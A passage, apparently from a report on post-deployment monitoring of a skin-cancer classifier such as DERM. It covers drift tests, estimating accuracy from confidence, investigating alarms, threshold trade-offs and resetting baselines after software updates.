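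Dreyer and colleagues propose a check that could catch less familiar problems. It flags a component if its contribution to an answer is more than three standard deviations above its average on reference images. With 64 independent components and normally distributed contributions, about 8% of ordinary images would trigger at least one flag. To reduce these false alarms, a clinic would have to limit monitoring to a few components or set a higher threshold.

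These methods have so far been tried on research collections. Pahde and colleagues, Rane and colleagues, and Dreyer and colleagues all used ISIC images, and Li and colleagues used published photographs. None of the four studies monitored a classifier in a working clinic.

Comparing missed cancers will be slow in a single clinic. A team needs about 140 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% sensitivity without ink and 85% with it. A clinic with 100 inked images a month, 6% of them cancers, would take nearly two years to collect that many. Photographing the same lesions with and without ink gives direct evidence much sooner.

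## Detecting change and estimating accuracy before diagnoses arrive

Tests for ink or rulers cover only the marks that a team has thought of. A hospital can also look for changes across all its images, patients and classifier outputs, and estimate the classifier's accuracy from its confidence, without waiting for diagnoses. These checks can detect a new camera or a different mix of patients within weeks. They are much worse at detecting missed cancers, because even a serious fall in sensitivity changes the output for only a few lesions in every thousand.

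### What to compare

The usual way to detect change is to compare a recent window of cases, such as the last month's, with a fixed reference set. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes monitoring a model's inputs from monitoring its outputs, and a skin clinic can do both.

The easiest comparisons use information the hospital already records, such as the clinic, phone model, software version, patient's age and location of the lesion. The hospital can also track the number of rejected photographs. In 2025, about seven in every 1,000 lesions failed DERM's image checks. If a hospital with that failure rate had 20 failures in its next 1,000 lesions, something would probably have changed, because chance alone would produce 20 or more failures less than once in 10,000 batches of that size.

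Output rates include the share of lesions flagged, the share given each label and the average confidence. Comparing features takes more work, but it can reveal changes in the pictures that no one recorded, such as those caused by a scratched lens.

A test that compares a hospital's images with the maker's training data may raise an alarm on the first day because the hospital has different patients and cameras. A better reference is a set of images from the same hospital, taken during a period when second reads and biopsies showed that the classifier was working well. The reference should also stay fixed, because a test that compares each month's images only with the previous month's may never raise an alarm about a lens that slowly gets dirtier.

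### Testing whether two sets of images differ

A team can compare features by training a domain classifier, a small network that classifies images as recent or reference. Suppose the team has 1,000 of each, trains the domain classifier on half of each set, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the domain classifier should do no better than chance, getting about 500 of the 1,000 test images right. Chance would produce 527 or more right answers about 5% of the time. A score of 560 would be strong evidence of a change, because chance would produce a score at least that high less than once in 10,000 tests.

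All pictures of one patient have to stay in the same half. Otherwise, the domain classifier could recognise a patient from its training data and score above 50% even if nothing had changed.

Another option is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a formula for the similarity of two images' features. Two identical images have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the features move apart. With reference images x and recent images y, the statistic is

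MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here k is the similarity between two images. If the average similarity is 0.60 between reference images, 0.62 between recent images and 0.55 between one image from each set, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To find out how often chance would produce a value that high, the team repeatedly shuffles all the images, splits them into two new sets and recalculates MMD². If nine of 999 shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 1%.

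MMD depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance, because every pair of images looks different if it falls too quickly and alike if it falls too slowly. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports that tests based on a domain classifier consistently outperformed the alternatives in experiments by Koch and colleagues. A domain classifier also learns from the recent images, so it may find differences that a distance from the training images misses, as the probes did in Tran's study of clinical photographs.

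### Window size and false alarms

A rate measured over a short window reflects changes quickly but varies a lot by chance. The earlier hypothetical classifier flagged 33.9% of lesions. At a hospital with 150 lesions a week, its flagged rate would stay within these ranges 95% of the time if nothing changed.

| Window | Lesions | Usual range of the flagged rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 150 | 26.3–41.5% |
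| 4 weeks | 600 | 30.1–37.7% |
| 13 weeks | 1,950 | 31.8–36.0% |
| 26 weeks | 3,900 | 32.4–35.4% |

A rise to 36.5% would be detectable in a 13-week window but not in a four-week one. The longer window responds more slowly because it mixes old cases with new ones. Four weeks after the rise, the 13-week average would be only 34.7%. A team can use both, with the short window for sudden faults and the long one for smaller changes.

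*CheXstray* (2022), a monitoring system for medical imaging AI, used 30-day windows that moved forward one day at a time and skipped any window with fewer than 150 exams. Each window shares 29 days with the next, so a single unusual day can affect 30 results in a row. Consecutive alarms from overlapping windows are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of alarms from separate months.

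Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a team runs one independent test a week with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tests ten measures each week at the same rate, it should expect 26 false alarms a year. Staff who investigate that many may start to ignore real alarms.

The team can instead decide how many false alarms it can handle. To limit them to about two a year from 520 tests, it would set the false-alarm rate for each test at 0.4%. This widens the usual range for the 13-week flagged rate to 30.8–37.0%, so a rise to 36.5% no longer triggers an alarm.

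In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should set these error rates in advance. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They say existing checks are often manual, occasional and prompted by a problem that has already occurred. For teams that run many tests, they point to methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

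They also separate two questions that a single alarm can confuse. A test for data change asks whether the recent cases come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A test for worse performance asks whether

M₀ − M₁ > τ

Here M₀ is performance before deployment, M₁ is performance now, and τ is the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. If τ is five percentage points, a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 92% should not raise the alarm, even if the team is certain it happened.

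This separation is useful because a large enough sample will reveal differences too small to affect any patient. If a domain classifier is right 51% of the time, the result is consistent with chance on 1,000 test images but would trigger an alarm at the 5% significance level on 10,000. However, the performance test needs diagnoses, and Dolin and colleagues describe the shortage of them as an open problem. They propose that the team test performance after finding a significant change in the data. A hospital that followed this order strictly could miss a fall in sensitivity if it affected too few images to trigger the first test.

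### What the tests have found in medical images

Most of the published experiments use chest X-rays. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in two kinds of summary. One came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. The other was the set of probabilities from a diagnostic network. They tried each separately and both together, according to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*.

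The two summaries can detect different problems. A new border around every picture could change the autoencoder's numbers without affecting any diagnosis. A change in the probabilities is more relevant to patients, but it could come from either a new mix of diseases or a new camera.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes simulations of two months of monitoring at 100 images a day. The method detected changes from chest X-rays to other X-rays, from adults to children, and from one public collection to another. A skin clinic would often need to detect subtler changes, such as a different lens on the same phone.

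*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* provides more useful evidence because the researchers also measured accuracy. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to recognise whether an X-ray came from new data. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the forest's probabilities for old and new images. For example, if 80% of old images and 88% of new ones have a probability below 0.6, the gap at that point is eight percentage points.

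The test detected a change of X-ray manufacturer (p < 0.001, compared with 0.41 without a change) and a change to younger or older patients. A move to images from the emergency department was harder to detect, with an average p-value of 0.05. The diagnostic network's AUROC fell in every case. Each change was abrupt and affected all the new images, so the results don't show how well the test would work if one of a hospital's ten clinics bought a new camera.

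A detectable change can also be harmless. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), a study of chest X-ray monitoring, makes this distinction in its title. In a skin clinic, a new phone might produce slightly warmer colours that a domain classifier detects every time, while the diagnoses stay the same. A fault that hides a few melanomas could do far more harm and be much harder to detect.

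### More cancers or more errors?

The flagged rate can rise because more patients have cancer or because the classifier makes more false alarms. The table compares several possible changes in the earlier example of 1,000 lesions.

| | Cancers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Cancers among flagged lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 95% | 70% | 33.9% | 57 of 339 (17%) |
| More cancers | 100 | 95% | 70% | 36.5% | 95 of 365 (26%) |
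| More false alarms | 60 | 95% | 67% | 36.5% | 57 of 365 (16%) |
| More missed cancers | 60 | 80% | 70% | 33.0% | 48 of 330 (15%) |
| Fewer cancers | 46 | 95% | 70% | 33.0% | 44 of 330 (13%) |

If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the team can calculate the share of lesions that are cancers from the flagged rate:

share with cancer = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

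At a flagged rate of 36.5%, this gives (0.365 − 0.30) ÷ 0.65, or 10%. But the flagged rate would be about the same if cancers had stayed at 6% and specificity had fallen to about 67%, and the formula would still give 10%. The formula assumes that the classifier performs as it did before, so it can't detect a change in performance.

Diagnoses for flagged lesions arrive fairly quickly and can distinguish between these two explanations. If cancers have become more common, about 26% of flagged lesions will be cancers, compared with 16% if false alarms have increased. About 100 flagged lesions are enough to tell these apart most of the time. Older patients or more referrals from a clinic for high-risk patients would also support the first explanation.

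A rise in missed cancers is harder to detect from the flagged rate. When sensitivity falls from 95% to 80%, the flagged rate falls only from 33.9% to 33.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change with a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital would need about 21,600 lesions. At 150 lesions a week, that would take nearly three years, during which the classifier would miss about 260 cancers.

Testing the full distribution of scores might not help. With 1,000 lesions in each window, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at the 5% significance level only if the cumulative distributions differ by about six percentage points at some score. The fall in sensitivity moves only nine lesions in 1,000 across the threshold. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test for changes in rare events because it gives more weight to the extremes of the distribution, but it would still have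 to detect the change from those few lesions.

The missed cancers also look like a fall in cancer frequency. At a flagged rate of 33.0%, the formula gives a cancer rate of 4.6%, as in the last row of the table. Diagnoses of the flagged lesions barely separate the two explanations, since they would include 48 cancers if the classifier had worsened and 44 if cancer had become less common. The cleared lesions differ more, with 12 missed cancers in the first case and about two in the second. The hospital therefore needs second reads of some cleared lesions to tell which explanation is right.

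Disease frequency can also change overall accuracy. If a classifier is right for 90% of moles and 60% of melanomas, it is 87% accurate when melanomas make up 10% of the images and 81% accurate when they make up 30%, even though its accuracy on moles and on melanomas stays the same.

Rikhye and colleagues measured a similar effect in 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. They counted an answer as right if the model's three most likely diagnoses included the main diagnosis given by a panel of dermatologists. The model was right for 71% of cases photographed by patients and 74% of those photographed by clinicians. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the model's development data, these figures rose to 79% and 84%.

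The model was the same in both comparisons. Dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 87% to 89% on patients' photographs and fell from 79% to 77% on clinicians' photographs, so the resampled cases do not seem to have been easier in general. A hospital that found its classifier less accurate than the maker had promised could make the same adjustment, using its own confirmed diagnoses, before concluding that the camera was at fault.

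### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A team can also estimate the classifier's accuracy on a new set of images from its confidence. The three basic methods below use q_i, the maximum softmax probability for image i, and M, the number of new images.

Average confidence takes the probabilities at face value:

estimated accuracy = (1/M) Σ q_i

If a classifier's average confidence is 87%, its estimated accuracy is also 87%. Networks are often overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high.

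Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects the average with validation images that have known diagnoses:

estimated accuracy = (1/M) Σ q_i − d

Here d is the average confidence on the validation images minus the true accuracy on them.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead finds a threshold, t, such that the share of validation images with confidence above t equals the validation accuracy. For new images,

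estimated accuracy = number of images with q_i > t ÷ M

The invented example below has ten validation images, eight of them classified correctly. It also has ten images from each of two new cameras, but the team does not yet know the diagnoses for these images.

| | Validation | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence for each image | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.70, 0.64, 0.58, 0.46 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85 |
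| Average confidence | 87% | 77% | 94% |
| DoC | 80% | 70% | 87% |
| ATC | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 60% | 50% |

On the validation images, average confidence is seven percentage points above accuracy, so DoC subtracts seven points from each later average. The classifier's confidence is above 0.75 on eight of the ten validation images, so ATC can use 0.75 as its threshold.

The classifier becomes less accurate with both cameras, but its confidence falls with camera A and rises with camera B. All three estimates fall with camera A, where ATC happens to be exactly right, and rise with camera B, where ATC has the largest error.

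### Calibrating each diagnosis separately

A single correction for all diagnoses can fail if the classifier is overconfident about common diseases and underconfident about rare ones. Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 validation images "mole" with 95% average confidence, and 90% of those labels are right. It labels the other 100 "melanoma" with 70% average confidence, and 80% of those labels are right. Overall, average confidence is 92.5% and accuracy is 89%, so DoC subtracts 3.5 points from the confidence of every answer.

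A new clinic has 600 mole labels and 400 melanoma labels, with the same average confidence for each label. Ordinary DoC estimates an accuracy of 81.5%. Class-wise calibration lowers the confidence of mole labels by five points and raises that of melanoma labels by ten, which gives an estimate of 86%.

The second estimate is right only if each label is as reliable in the new clinic as it was before, which may not be true when disease frequency changes. In the earlier table, an increase in cancers from 60 to 100 raised the share of flagged lesions that were cancers from 17% to 26%, even though the classifier hadn't changed. Class-wise calibration handles a different mix of labels better than a single correction, but it doesn't remove the effect of disease frequency.

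Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested class-wise calibration on everyday photographs in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). They calibrated on images from ten classes and tested on images from only the two rarest classes. Class-wise calibration reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 percentage points, which is still large.

### MOVAL on seven outside skin collections

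The same researchers built MOVAL, a tool that applies class-wise calibration to several confidence scores and averages the results of three methods. It estimates accuracy, sensitivity, precision (positive predictive value), AUROC and F1, calibrating the scores separately for each measure.

The skin test used a ResNet-50 trained on 70% of HAM10000, with the remaining 30% used for calibration. Its performance was then estimated on seven outside collections of 200 to 12,413 images. The mix of diagnoses differed widely. Melanomas made up 11% of HAM10000, 23% of the Barcelona collection and less than 1% of a Vienna collection in which all the other images were moles.

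The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true performance across the seven collections. Every row except MOVAL uses maximum softmax probability.

| Method | Accuracy, one correction | Accuracy, class-wise | Sensitivity, one correction | Sensitivity, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncorrected | 20.8 | – | 44.4 | – |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 11.0 | 11.1 | 37.1 | 28.1 |
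| DoC | 15.3 | 15.1 | 41.2 | 29.8 |
| ATC | 8.3 | 6.0 | 24.9 | 24.0 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 6.9 | 4.7 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| MOVAL, average of three methods | – | 3.9 | – | 23.0 |

MOVAL estimated accuracy much better than the simpler methods did. The reported 43% reduction in error on real-world classification matches the fall from 6.9 to 3.9 points. But a classifier can be highly accurate and still miss cancers. One that labelled all 4,365 images in the Vienna collection as moles would be 99.2% accurate and miss all 34 melanomas.

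MOVAL's estimates of sensitivity were off by 23.0 points on average, barely better than the 23.6 from an existing method. If the true sensitivity were 70%, an error of that size would give an estimate of 47% or 93%. The pooled error for all the classification tests was lower, at 15.8 points, because it also includes two collections of everyday images, where MOVAL's errors were 9.5 and 15.1 points.

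Other measures were also difficult to estimate on skin images. MOVAL's average error was 18.7 points for precision, 23.2 for F1 and 14.7 for AUROC. An uncalibrated score based on the network's raw outputs estimated AUROC slightly better, with an error of 13.7 points.

The sensitivity figure is an average over the diagnoses present in each collection, so it may overstate or understate the error for melanoma. One collection had only two dermatofibromas, a harmless kind of skin lump, so the true sensitivity for that diagnosis could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even a good estimator would be likely to have a large error there.

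Having too little calibration data may also have contributed. On everyday images, the average error in estimated sensitivity was 9.5 points with 3,000 validation images, 11.0 with 600 and 25.2 with 90. Li and colleagues recommend about 60 images per class, but a 30 per cent sample of HAM10000 would contain only about 35 dermatofibromas and 43 vascular lesions.

The random split of HAM10000 may have put photographs of the same lesion in both the training and validation sets, as may also have happened in Islam and Ferdouse's study. This overlap would probably make the calibrated estimates too high. The researchers also chose different combinations of methods for different measures. If they based those choices on results from the test collections, a new hospital should expect larger errors.

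### Why confident errors defeat the estimates

MOVAL estimates sensitivity for a diagnosis by comparing two sums. The first adds the calibrated probabilities of that diagnosis over the images with that label. The second adds them over all images:

estimated sensitivity for melanoma = Σ p_i over images labelled melanoma ÷ Σ p_i over all images

The versions of MOVAL without a threshold take the confidence left over from the label the network chose and divide it equally among the other diagnoses, ignoring the network's own scores for them. With seven diagnoses, if the network labels an image as a mole with 94% confidence, MOVAL assigns melanoma a probability of 1%, whether the network's melanoma score was 0.04 or 0.001.

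Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 1,000 lesions as melanoma, with an average calibrated confidence of 80%. The expected number of melanomas among them is 80. The other 900 lesions have an average calibrated melanoma probability of 2%, which adds 18 expected melanomas. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 80 ÷ 98, or 82%.

A new camera then causes the network to label 20 of the 80 correctly identified melanomas as moles, each with 99% confidence. True sensitivity falls to 60 ÷ 98, or 61%. If the remaining 80 melanoma labels still have an average confidence of 80%, they contribute 64 expected melanomas. The 20 new mole labels add only 0.2 to the 18 expected among the other mole labels, so the estimated sensitivity is 64 ÷ 82.2, or 78%.

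The estimate misses most of the decline because the expected number of melanomas has fallen from 98 to 82. Missed cancers look like a fall in cancer frequency, as they do in the flagged rate. Better calibration on the old camera's images can't solve this, because those images don't show how the new camera will affect the network's confidence.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that estimating performance from unlabelled images requires assuming some connection between confidence and correctness. They designed MOVAL for changes of equipment or site that leave this connection mostly intact. The connection can weaken over time even if the camera stays the same. For example, Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury from patient data. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients well, but their probabilities became less accurate.

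Some changes don't appear in the images or scores. If pathologists began to diagnose melanoma in lesions that they used to call atypical moles, the classifier's sensitivity could fall immediately. The photographs, features and confidence scores would stay the same, so no test of them could detect the change.

A hospital can check more cases when the estimated accuracy falls, but should keep checking some even when the estimate is steady. Li and colleagues recommend manual review if the estimate falls below the hospital's standard, if different confidence scores disagree widely, or if the estimated mix of diseases changes substantially. For more severe changes, they recommend testing the calibration on a small set of new cases with diagnoses.

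Even a very small sample can be informative. If true sensitivity is 80%, the proportion detected in a random sample of ten melanomas will differ from that by about ten percentage points on average, less than half of MOVAL's average error across skin diagnoses. A random sample is hard to find, though, because it has to include melanomas that the classifier missed.

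## Investigating an alarm and deciding what to do

When a monitoring measure crosses its limit, the cause may be a late batch of biopsy results, the wrong lens, a different group of patients, a software update or a weakness in the network. Each cause needs a different response. Finding the cause can take weeks, so the hospital has to decide whether to keep discharging patients in the meantime.

### Protecting patients during the inquiry

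The quickest protection is to restore second reads. Suppose a hospital photographs 150 lesions a week and takes four weeks to investigate an alarm, and the classifier's sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 80%. If 6% of lesions are cancers and specificity is still 70%, the classifier will clear about 402 lesions, including seven cancers. A second reader who recognises two in three would find about five of them. At £17 a read, this would cost about £6,800. If the alarm is false, the second reader would find about one cancer for the same cost.

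The hospital also has to consider patients it discharged before the alarm. If sensitivity fell ten weeks earlier, the classifier has since cleared about 1,005 lesions, 18 of them cancers. Dermatologists can review the stored photographs without recalling every patient. This would cost £17,000 and find about 12 of the 18 cancers.

Investigating an alarm and deciding what to do both require dermatologists with time to spare. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a regional rollout. A fault in a version used across that rollout could leave 18 trusts looking for second readers in the same week.

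### The order of inquiry

The team should start with causes that are quick to check and can be mistaken for other causes. For example, missing biopsy results can look like a change in the patient population, and a wrong lens can look like a weakness in the network.

| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Missing, duplicated or late diagnoses | Recount by date of photograph, using only months with nearly complete results |
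| Hardware or staff change | Errors cluster at one clinic or with one phone, lens or photographer | Photograph the same lesions with approved equipment |
| Patient mix | Ages, referral sources or diseases change, but accuracy within each disease does not | Compare similar patients before and after |
| Software version | Errors begin at a release, at every site that installed it | Score the same images with both versions |
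| The network | Errors share a disease or a visual feature, and the other tests find nothing | Review each case and test edited images |

An error in the data can trigger an alarm when nothing has changed in the clinic. On the cumulative-sum chart described earlier, each missed melanoma adds 13 points and the alarm sounds at 40. If a search for returning patients finds four old misses in one week and staff enter them by the date they were found, the chart jumps from zero to 52, even though the photographs may have been taken over two years.

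Missing results make cancer look rarer, so a hospital can check for them by comparing its cancer rate with those of earlier years. In their reply to critics, Thomas and colleagues give the share of urgent referrals that proved to be melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or a rare skin cancer. From 2009 to 2021, it varied between 4.2% and 9.6% in Birmingham and between 7.0% and 9.9% in West Suffolk. In their study, the rates were 4.2% in Birmingham and 6.2% in West Suffolk. The West Suffolk rate was below its earlier range, which the researchers attributed to delays in surgery, pathology and data collection.

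If the data are sound, the team can group the errors by clinic, phone, lens and photographer. Suppose ten clinics see equal numbers of cancers, and six of eight missed cancers come from one of them. Chance alone would put six or more at a single clinic only about once in 4,300 batches of eight. An audit of that clinic might find that staff were using the wrong lens, like the unapproved dermatoscope at the two English trusts.

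Staff can also change which lesions reach the classifier. According to the counts in the reply, staff at Birmingham excluded 3.2% of patients because of hair, tattoos or scars while version A was in use, and 4.6% with version B. At West Suffolk, the share rose from 3.7% to 6.7%. Neither rise is likely to be due to chance. Staff may have applied the rule more strictly or recorded their reasons differently, since the "multiple exclusions" category shrank at both trusts.

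The patients also seem to have changed. Among the lesions Thomas and colleagues analysed, the share from patients aged 70 or over fell from 34% to 29% at Birmingham and from 45% to 35% at West Suffolk. Younger patients have fewer skin cancers, so this could explain some of the fall in the cancer rate. But the analysis included only lesions with a final diagnosis, and older patients may have been more likely to be waiting for a biopsy. Comparing the ages of everyone referred would help separate the two explanations.

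To test new software, the maker should run the old and new versions on the same images. Suppose the old version flags 190 of 200 proven melanomas and the new one flags 180, missing 12 that the old one flagged and flagging two that it missed. If the versions were equally sensitive, a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would occur about 1% of the time. The published comparison of DERM's two versions used different patients in different months, so it can't separate the effect of the software from changes in patient age, exclusions and missing diagnoses.

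Even without an update, the maker should rerun a fixed set of images and check that the scores are identical. If they aren't, something around the network has changed, such as the way a phone's operating system compresses pictures.

Guan and colleagues describe more formal ways to separate causes. The Duo detector uses a model's outputs to detect changes in disease frequency and features from a separate network to detect changes in the images. It worked well on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Another method maps how hospital practices affect the data. It traced the failure of a pneumonia risk model at a new hospital to different rules for admitting patients to intensive care. A skin clinic could have a similar problem if local GPs began to refer only lesions they had already examined with a dermatoscope.

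### Reviewing each missed cancer

Comparing groups can locate a problem, but the team also has to work out why the classifier missed each cancer. Thomas and colleagues describe the procedure for DERM. Reviewers first read the pathology report for the cancer's type and stage, signs of spread along nerves or blood vessels, and any doubt about the diagnosis. Three dermatologists and an AI expert then examine the images and case details. They decide whether staff should have excluded the lesion, there was another technical problem, the cancer looked unusual, or the AI performed badly. The process can also include adversarial testing to find small changes to an image that alter the classifier's answer.

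The pathology needs checking because some apparent misses are disputed diagnoses. Thomas and colleagues cite a large study that found pathologists' diagnoses neither accurate nor reproducible across the range from moderately atypical moles to early invasive melanoma. If a second pathologist calls the lesion an atypical mole, the classifier may not have missed a melanoma.

The three rare cancers that DERM's version A labelled benign show that the response to a missed cancer depends on why it was missed. Two were melanoma deposits under normal-looking skin. Lowering the melanoma threshold would be a poor response to these, because a threshold low enough to flag them would probably also flag a lot of normal skin. Reviewers judged both cases unsuitable for the service, and better checks by the staff who select lesions might have kept them out.

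The lymphoma was visible on the skin, but DERM has no label for it. The maker could add a reject class, train the network on more rare cancers, or rely on second reads. Version B sent all three of its rare cancers to a specialist, but at version A's rate of 13 in 16, all three would be sent by chance about half the time.

Reviewers who already know that a lesion was cancer may be too ready to call it unsuitable. To guard against this, the hospital can mix missed cancers with caught cancers and harmless lesions, and have the dermatologists judge whether each was suitable before they see the diagnosis. The hospital should also report sensitivity both with and without the lesions judged unsuitable.

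If the patient was discharged and came back, the panel also has to judge whether the cancer was there the first time. Before July 2021, four lesions went through the Birmingham service twice and proved to be cancer the second time, two of them melanomas. DERM had referred each one for a dermatologist's review, or staff had excluded it from DERM. Because DERM had not cleared any of them, retraining the classifier would not have prevented those delays.

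Thomas and colleagues recommend recording every missed cancer in a risk register and setting a limit that triggers a deeper review. A hospital might set that limit at three misses with the same cause in six months. One unusual miss would then not trigger a review, but a third miss caused by blurred photographs from the same clinic would.

### How reliance on the classifier hides its errors

An investigation depends on clinicians noticing when the classifier is wrong. If they start to trust its labels too much, they may record fewer errors even as the service gets worse.

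In the earlier example, a true sensitivity of 80% looks like 86% if a second reader finds eight of the 12 missed cancers. If the reader accepts half of the benign labels without really checking them, he finds four, and the calculated sensitivity is 92%. If he accepts them all, it is 100%.

Second readers can easily develop this kind of trust. With DERM's version A, they found one cancer in about every 130 reads, so a reader could go weeks without seeing one. Readers also know DERM's result before they open a case, because they receive only patients it has marked for discharge.

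To hide the label, a service would have to mix in some flagged cases and ask the reader for a diagnosis before revealing DERM's answer. It could also add old photographs of proven melanomas, kept clearly separate from live patient records. If readers recognised 17 of 20 of these melanomas in the spring and nine of 20 in the autumn, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The cause could be tiredness rather than trust in DERM, but either way second reads would protect patients less than before.

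Thomas and colleagues suggest that published results should explain how clinicians used the classifier to make the final diagnosis, so that readers can spot heavy reliance on it. Patients and GPs may rely on it too. If a patient is wrongly told that a mole is harmless, the patient may wait longer before returning and a GP may hesitate to refer the mole again, and both delays keep the error out of the hospital's figures.

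### Choosing a response

Guan and colleagues say that applying the same correction to every failure is like treating a patient before diagnosing them. For instance, changing the threshold can't fix a wrong lens, and retraining can't recover missing biopsy results.

If the errors come from one clinic or one kind of lesion, the hospital can restrict which lesions the classifier reads. Suspending the classifier at a clinic that supplies a tenth of the lesions would add about 66 dermatologist reviews for every 1,000 lesions across the hospital. This is a small burden if most of the missed cancers came from that clinic. But if the errors clustered there by chance, the hospital will have added the work without solving the problem.

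Going back to the earlier software version makes sense only if the update caused the errors and the maker still supports the earlier version. It also brings back that version's weaknesses. At Birmingham, version B of DERM cleared 1,333 of 1,815 harmless lesions. At version A's rate, DERM would have cleared about 896 and sent another 437 harmless lesions to a dermatologist. Version A would also have referred about 47 more of the lesions that needed a specialist, most of them probably precancers and atypical moles, which works out to more than nine extra harmless referrals for each additional lesion that needed one.

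Retraining can correct a real weakness in the network, but it is slow and can cause new errors. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new cases gets worse at ones it used to handle. A network retrained on images from a new camera might get worse at recognizing a rare type of melanoma. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old images into the new training data or by keeping part of the network fixed. They still have to test the new version on every important disease and patient group, because average performance can improve even when performance on one of them gets worse.

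Some methods adapt a network to a new hospital without new diagnoses by making the features of old and new images more alike. They risk the problem Tran found with adversarial training, where clinical photographs ended up looking more typical than the dermoscopic images.

Stopping the classifier removes its errors but sends every patient to a dermatologist, which adds 661 lesions per 1,000 in the original example. Thomas and colleagues report that after the pandemic, hospitals often cancelled routine clinics to make room for urgent referrals. About a quarter of melanomas are found through routine referrals or follow-up appointments, so stopping could delay melanoma diagnoses in patients DERM never assessed. Stopping is still the right choice if the classifier is missing many cancers and the hospital can't find enough second readers.

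### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose the inquiry finds that the classifier gives some cancers lower scores when they are photographed with a new type of phone. In this invented example, 60 of 1,000 lesions are cancers, and the same threshold applies to all cancers. Sensitivity has fallen to 80%, and the maker considers lowering the threshold until it can correct the images.

| Threshold | Cancers missed | Harmless lesions flagged | All lesions flagged | Extra referrals |
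|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 282 | 330 | – |
| 0.03 | 8 | 376 | 428 | 98 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 489 | 544 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 658 | 715 | 385 |

The first reduction in the threshold finds four more cancers and adds 98 referrals, or about 25 per additional cancer. The last finds two more and adds another 171 referrals, or about 86 per additional cancer. Restoring the original sensitivity of 95% would require a threshold of 0.01, at which the classifier would clear only 285 lesions, compared with 661 before the fault.

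Keeping the threshold at 0.05 and giving all 670 cleared lesions a second read would find about eight of the 12 missed cancers for £11,400. The readers would also send harmless lesions to the hospital. Second readers at the two English trusts overturned 39% of DERM's discharges, and the same rate here would mean about 260 extra referrals. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would find almost as many cancers with fewer referrals and no second reads, but it would miss a cancer that scores 0.001, which a second reader might find.

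The maker should test the new threshold on images that were not used to choose it. With only 12 missed cancers, a threshold that catches nine of them may work less well on new images. If possible, the maker should lower the threshold only for the new phone, because lowering it everywhere would cause unnecessary referrals from clinics whose pictures are normal.

### Why an update resets the baseline

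After an update, the old alarm limits no longer apply. When Birmingham moved from version A to version B, the share of patients that DERM marked for discharge rose from 26.7% to 41.2%. In a week with 150 patients, chance would rarely move the old rate by more than seven percentage points, so a chart based on version A would probably have raised an alarm in the first week. The makers intended this rise, since they had designed version B to clear more harmless lesions.

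Keeping the old baseline can also hide a real fault. If a faulty lens later brought version B's discharge rate back down to 27%, a chart based on version A would show a normal week.

Accuracy figures also need a new baseline for each version. At Birmingham, version A labelled 95.0% of melanomas correctly and version B labelled 100%, so the combined figure of 96.5% (191 of 198) is accurate for neither. The team should start a new cumulative-sum chart at zero for version B and keep the old one open for version A's diagnoses that arrive late.

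Even a comparison between baselines can mislead if the patients have changed. At Birmingham, confirmed cancers fell from 16% of the analysed lesions with version A to 7% with version B. The share of lesions with a main cancer label that really were skin cancer also fell, from 25% to 17%, which makes version B look worse. If confirmed cancers had stayed at 16%, version B's sensitivity and specificity would have given a share of about 35%.

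A maker can connect the two baselines by running the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks before it goes live. Both versions score every image, but only the old version's scores affect patient care. The hospital then knows how much of the change in discharge rate comes from the software, and dermatologists can review the lesions on which the versions disagree.

### Reporting duties in the UK

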